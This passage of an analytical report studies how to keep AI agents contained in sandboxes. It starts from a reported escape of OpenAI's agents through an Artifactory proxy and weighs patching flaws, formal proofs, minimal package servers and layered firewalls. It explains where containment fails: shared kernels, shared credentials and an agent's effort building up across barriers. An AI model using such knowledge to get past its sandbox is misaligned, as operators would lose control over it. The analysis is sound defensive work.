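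In some other evaluations in 2026, at Anthropic and elsewhere, the network was open by mistake. Those agents had no permitted interface to get past, so their behaviour cannot show whether limiting an agent to one interface works. An operator can catch this mistake by trying to connect to a forbidden address from inside the sandbox before the agent starts. The same check would have found no problem on OpenAI's rebuilt server on July 6, when the three attempts to reach outside addresses failed.

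## Whether the remaining interface can be cleared of flaws

Closing four of five interfaces gives strong protection, even against an exhaustive search, if defenders can find and fix the flaws in the fifth before an agent does, but it achieves much less if the agent can always find another flaw within days. Artifactory is a useful case because it came under intense scrutiny after OpenAI's agents escaped through it.

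### Forty-three advisories in 33 days

JFrog lists 20 Artifactory flaws that it announced between December 2021 and January 2026, and 43 between July 27 and August 28, 2026.

| Severity | December 2021 to January 2026 | July 27 to August 28, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 3 | 1 |
| High | 4 | 17 |
| Medium | 11 | 23 |
| Low | 2 | 2 |

The earlier pace was about five flaws a year. Forty-three flaws in 33 days is almost 100 times as fast, but JFrog announced them in four batches (13, 25, four and one), so this figure depends on starting the count with the first batch. If we count from the last of the older announcements, on January 4, the pace rose about 13-fold.

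The rise is hard to interpret, partly because JFrog's list does not name the finders of the 2026 flaws. ToolsLib reports that eight of the flaws fixed in the July release came from OpenAI's findings, which leaves 35 that JFrog's engineers, its customers or outside researchers may have found. The dates also don't reliably show when JFrog learned of the flaws. Four of the 13 July entries list fixes in versions older than the July release, so JFrog must have known about those flaws for some time before announcing them.

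Many of the flaws would not have helped an agent escape. Six reveal only the names or descriptions of private packages, and at least five require something a sandboxed agent would not normally have, such as write access to stored login sessions. But eight require no login, and many of the rest require only an ordinary login, which OpenAI's agents had until July.

JFrog disclosed the most serious flaw last, on August 28, after 42 other announcements. The flaw might allow anyone who could connect to an Artifactory server in its default configuration to become an administrator without logging in. The batches of announcements had shrunk from 25 to four, so an observer might have concluded that few flaws remained.

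An update may have introduced this flaw, because JFrog lists it only for version 7.111.4 onwards. Two of the July flaws appear only from version 7.146 onwards, and three of the August flaws appear only in 7.161, the newest line. Defenders cannot clear a product of flaws if updates keep adding new ones.

Attackers were using the August 28 flaw by September 2, when the US cyber security agency CISA added it to its list of exploited flaws, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026). CISA added two more Artifactory flaws on September 11. Smith (2026), in *More JFrog Artifactory Bugs Are Under Attack, and All Three Have Patches*, reports that the security company Wiz found the critical flaw in 49% of the installations it scanned, two weeks after the fix came out. For the other two flaws, the share was 62% after a month and 59% after six weeks.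 Zorz (2026), in *OpenInfra Europe's JFrog Artifactory instance breached, packages potentially compromised*, describes a breach of one organisation's server that September.

JFrog also classifies each flaw by type. The types matter for deciding which defences could have worked.

| Type of flaw | Entries, July 27 to August 28 |
|---|---|
| Missing or wrong permission checks | 18 |
| Faulty checks on logins, tokens or sessions | 8 |
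| Requests to unintended addresses | 6 |
| File paths that lead outside the intended location | 4 |
| Other, such as exposed secrets | 7 |

None of the 43 flaws is a memory error, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not. Fuzzers are good at finding memory errors because these often crash the program. A fuzzer that watches only for crashes would probably miss most of the 43.

### Do flaws run out?

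Security researchers were arguing about whether software can be cleared of flaws long before AI agents could find them. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla fitted statistical models to the records of flaws in several operating systems and could not rule out that people kept finding flaws at a constant rate for years. If they do, the supply is so large that fixing one flaw hardly affects an attacker's chances of finding another. But announcing the flaw helps attackers break into systems whose owners have not yet installed the fix, as in the September attacks on Artifactory.

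Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They studied OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful code review, and traced each flaw to the version that introduced it. Of the flaws reported over the seven and a half years they studied, 62% were already in the code at the start. People reported these old flaws less and less often, so the supply was shrinking, but slowly. The median old flaw lasted at least 2.6 years.

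The two results are compatible. Rescorla found no clear decline, but the K/t law predicts a slow one, and a slow decline in old code is easy to miss when new code keeps adding flaws. For an operator, the speed of the decline matters more than whether there is one, because OpenAI's agents got through the rebuilt Artifactory in about two days.

It also matters whether defenders find the same flaws as the agent. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used records from browsers, Android and OpenSSL to estimate that 15% to 20% of flaws are found independently by at least two parties within a year. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied about 200 privately held zero-days and found that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of them a year. This figure may be lower because people who keep zero-days for later use have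 reason to prefer those that others are unlikely to find.

Suppose defenders fix 40 flaws in a package proxy, and an agent then finds ten in the original version. If two of the ten are among the 40, a standard estimate from ecology puts the total at 40 × 10 / 2 = 200 flaws, and the agent can still use eight of its ten. If eight of the ten are among the 40, the estimate falls to 50, but the agent can still use two. Both estimates are probably too low, because the defenders and the agent both tend to find the easy flaws, which increases the overlap.

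The defenders need to have fixed every flaw the agent finds. If the agent finds ten and each has an independent 80% chance of having been fixed, the chance that all ten were fixed is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%. A 50% chance would require an overlap of about 93% per flaw, far more than either study found among people.

Defenders might come closer to clearing the interface of flaws by searching with the same model that the agent uses. Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws hints at this, since 1,654 of its 7,349 entries (about 23%) are duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of the company's own findings, so its models do find some flaws repeatedly, although one bug can also produce two reports if it shows up in two places. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) instead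 takes the rise in duplicates as a sign that other people had found the bugs first, which does not match Anthropic's definition.

An operator might therefore remove most of the flaws the agent would find by running the agent's own model against the proxy for much longer than the agent could. The operator would have to repeat the search after each update to the proxy and each new model. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) notes that language models found under 20% of the flaws in one benchmark, CyberGym, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

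### What AI searches have found in well-tested software

Years of fuzzing and review did not clear Firefox of serious flaws. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 searched the browser for two weeks in early 2026 and found 22 flaws, 14 of which Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated as high severity. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* that this is almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in all of 2025. The model therefore found serious flaws about five times as fast as Mozilla had been fixing them.

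The results for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were very different. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German AI site, reports that the maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, spent hours in May checking five flaws that a stronger model, Mythos Preview, had marked as confirmed. One was real, and it was low severity. According to VulnCheck, by November the curl project had rejected 19 of a later group of 34 reports from Anthropic, confirmed six as low severity, and left nine undecided.

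Curl may be nearly free of serious flaws that these models can recognise. If so, the case for limiting an agent to a single interface is stronger, because some software can survive a strong search. An operator choosing between two proxies could then search both with the best available model and prefer the one where it finds less. The result would apply only to that model and the versions searched.

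Anthropic's overall count of flaws does not show whether they are running out. The total rose by about 3,100 between May and early September, then by about 11,800 in the next two months, but Anthropic was searching more projects, and probably with better models. To find out whether flaws are running out, it would have to search the same program again after the maintainers had fixed the first findings and changed nothing else.

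### The queue for repairs

Finding a flaw makes the proxy safer only when somebody fixes it and the operator installs the fix. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports VulnCheck's November 2026 count of the ledger, which came to 5,276 flaws after duplicates and withdrawn entries were removed. Of these, 217 (about 4%) were marked as fixed, 4,866 more had been sent to maintainers, and 193 had not yet been sent to anyone.

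VulnCheck's assessment is probably too harsh. The company sells data about flaws and has criticized Anthropic's project from the start. On its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counts 629 fixes among 5,087 reported flaws, or about 12%. According to KIberblick, the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, while VulnCheck counted only entries with the status "fixed".

The queue is growing even by Anthropic's figures. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the totals for May 22, which can be compared with those for November 2.

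| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws with a fix rose from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. Maintainers fixed about three a day over this period. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to fix the rest, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

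Flaws must be reviewed and reported before they join this queue. By November, outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidate flaws the models had found. They judged 94% of those reviewed to be real, but Anthropic says it has not reported many confirmed bugs because of limited capacity. Some maintainers have asked for unreviewed reports instead, which means they have to do the checking themselves. KIberblick notes that curl now accepts low- and medium-severity reports only in public because it was receiving so many.

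An operator with one proxy has to wait only for the repairs to that proxy and the software it depends on, which is an advantage of having one interface. JFrog's 43 advisories show that a company under pressure can fix many flaws quickly, but the Wiz figures show that the customers were slower to install the fixes. An operator who installs each update the same day avoids that delay, but is still exposed between an agent's discovery of a flaw and the maker's fix.

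AI could also write the fixes. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws. They counted a repair as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing the program's behaviour. Few repairs met this standard. The models often blocked only some of the vulnerable paths, or added a check that passed the tests without removing the cause. An agent that found the original flaw would be well placed to find what such a repair missed. Newer models may do better, and six difficult flaws are a small sample.

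### Proof instead of search

If a search finds no flaws, a better one still might. A formal proof can rule out a type of flaw for every possible input. The proof's author writes down exactly what the program must do, then shows mathematically that the code does it, and a computer checks each step.

The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that its 8,700 lines of C code do only what the specification allows. Testing had found 16 defects before the proof began, and work on the proof revealed another 144. Later proofs extended the result to the compiled program on some processors and showed that the kernel can keep programs from reading or changing one another's data.

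The seL4 proofs assume that the processor works as documented, that the start-up code is correct, and that devices cannot write to memory without permission. They do not cover information leaks through timing. An agent on a machine running seL4 could still attack the hardware, or any unverified program that has access to what the agent is trying to reach.

The original proof took about 20 person-years. At the same rate per line, a proof of Amazon's Firecracker, which has 50,000 lines, would take about 115 person-years. Few operators could have considered a proof on this scale for a package proxy.

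AI has made proofs much less work to produce. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic describes a project in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. These properties are narrower than those proved for seL4. For one library, Claude proved that test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, provided the programs do only one thing at a time.

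A proof of that kind would have excluded none of the 43 Artifactory flaws, because none was a memory error. To exclude the 18 faulty permission checks, a proof would need a specification of who may do what with every type of package, token and account. JFrog's engineers would have to write that specification without mistakes, because if it gave some role too much power, code that did the same would still pass the proof.

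A specification is much easier to write for a simple server. "Return a file from this folder or return an error" is nearly complete for a server that only serves packages. A second rule could forbid the server from opening connections of its own. If the server were proved to follow both rules, an agent could not find a way around either one, however long it searched, unless one of the proof's assumptions was false.

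### A server with less to do

Such a server would avoid most of the Artifactory flaws even without a proof. If every sandbox may read every file, the server has no permissions to check. If it has no accounts, it has no logins or tokens to forge, and if it never fetches anything, an agent cannot make it contact the wrong address. These three types of flaw make up 32 of the 43. The server could still have a bug in how it interprets file paths, so the folder should contain only packages.

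Switching off unneeded package formats in Artifactory would have helped less. Only 11 of the 43 flaws involve a particular type of repository, such as one for PHP or .NET packages. Most of the others are in functions that all formats share.

To run a server like this, the operator must collect the packages in advance and keep the copies up to date. OpenHands, which recommends such an offline registry, argues that if somebody compromises the registry, the agent "fails — but it does not escape". That claim is too confident, because an agent that takes over the registry could attack the machine it runs on or other sandboxes that download from it. But the agent would not gain the internet connection that OpenAI's agents got from Artifactory.

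If the copies are read-only, agents also cannot leave messages for one another in them. The operator could attach the folder to each sandbox as a read-only disk instead of running a package server. The agent would then have no network interface to search for flaws, and the kernel or hypervisor would be the main boundary.

An agent that can't download packages will fail some tasks because a package is missing or too old. The operator could let agents request additions, for a separate system to download later. That creates a new interface, but it could be as simple as a list of package names and version numbers, with a person or a strict program checking each line. A program that checks a short line of text could realistically be proved correct. The downloading system would still need care, because an attacker could publish a hostile package and get the agent to request it.

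### A second barrier

If an operator has to keep a large proxy, another option is to assume that it will fail and put a second barrier behind it. This could be a firewall that lets the proxy contact only a few registries. To get out, the agent has to breach both, so

risk of a breach = chance of breaching the proxy × chance of then breaching the firewall

As with OpenAI's two layers of network isolation, each barrier's ordinary chance of failure can be used in this formula only if the failures are independent. Suppose the proxy and the firewall each have a 3% chance of a usable flaw of their own, and both run on a kernel that has a 2% chance of a flaw that defeats both. Each barrier then has about a 4.9% chance of failing. Multiplying these chances gives 0.24%, but the real risk is about 2.1%, nearly nine times as high. Almost all of that risk comes from the kernel, so improving the proxy's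 code would hardly reduce it. Moving the firewall to another machine would help more, but the benefit would be smaller if that machine ran the same kernel version, because the agent might be able to use the same flaw on both.

Barriers can fail together even when they share no software. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 people separately wrote a program to the same specification. In a million tests, the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Some parts of the problem were hard, and different people made mistakes in them. Two firewalls from different companies may likewise have similar flaws.

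A second barrier is also less valuable against a persistent agent. The agent can keep its access to the proxy while it works on the firewall, so the effort adds up instead of multiplying. If each barrier takes 12 hours to breach, both take about 24. The chances that each barrier has a flaw the agent can find still multiply, if they are independent. If that chance is 20% for each barrier, adding a second one cuts the risk of a breach from 20% to 4%. If it is 90%, the risk falls only to 81%, and the main benefit of the second barrier is the extra 12 hours, which is useful only if somebody is watching.

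The usual stronger barrier for the sandbox itself is a hypervisor. In its guidance on cloud services, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre treats hypervisors as stronger than containers for separating customers who do not trust one another. A hypervisor still needs updates and its own defences. Anthropic's list of AI-found flaws includes a high-severity one in Firecracker and a medium-severity one in runc, which many sandboxes use to run containers. Running containers inside small virtual machines would at least require an agent to get past two different kinds of software.

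Shared credentials can defeat the second barrier even if it has no flaws. If the proxy stores a password that can change the firewall's rules, an agent that takes over the proxy can open the firewall. The same applies if one administrator account controls both. The operator therefore has to manage the firewall from a system that neither the sandbox nor the proxy can reach.
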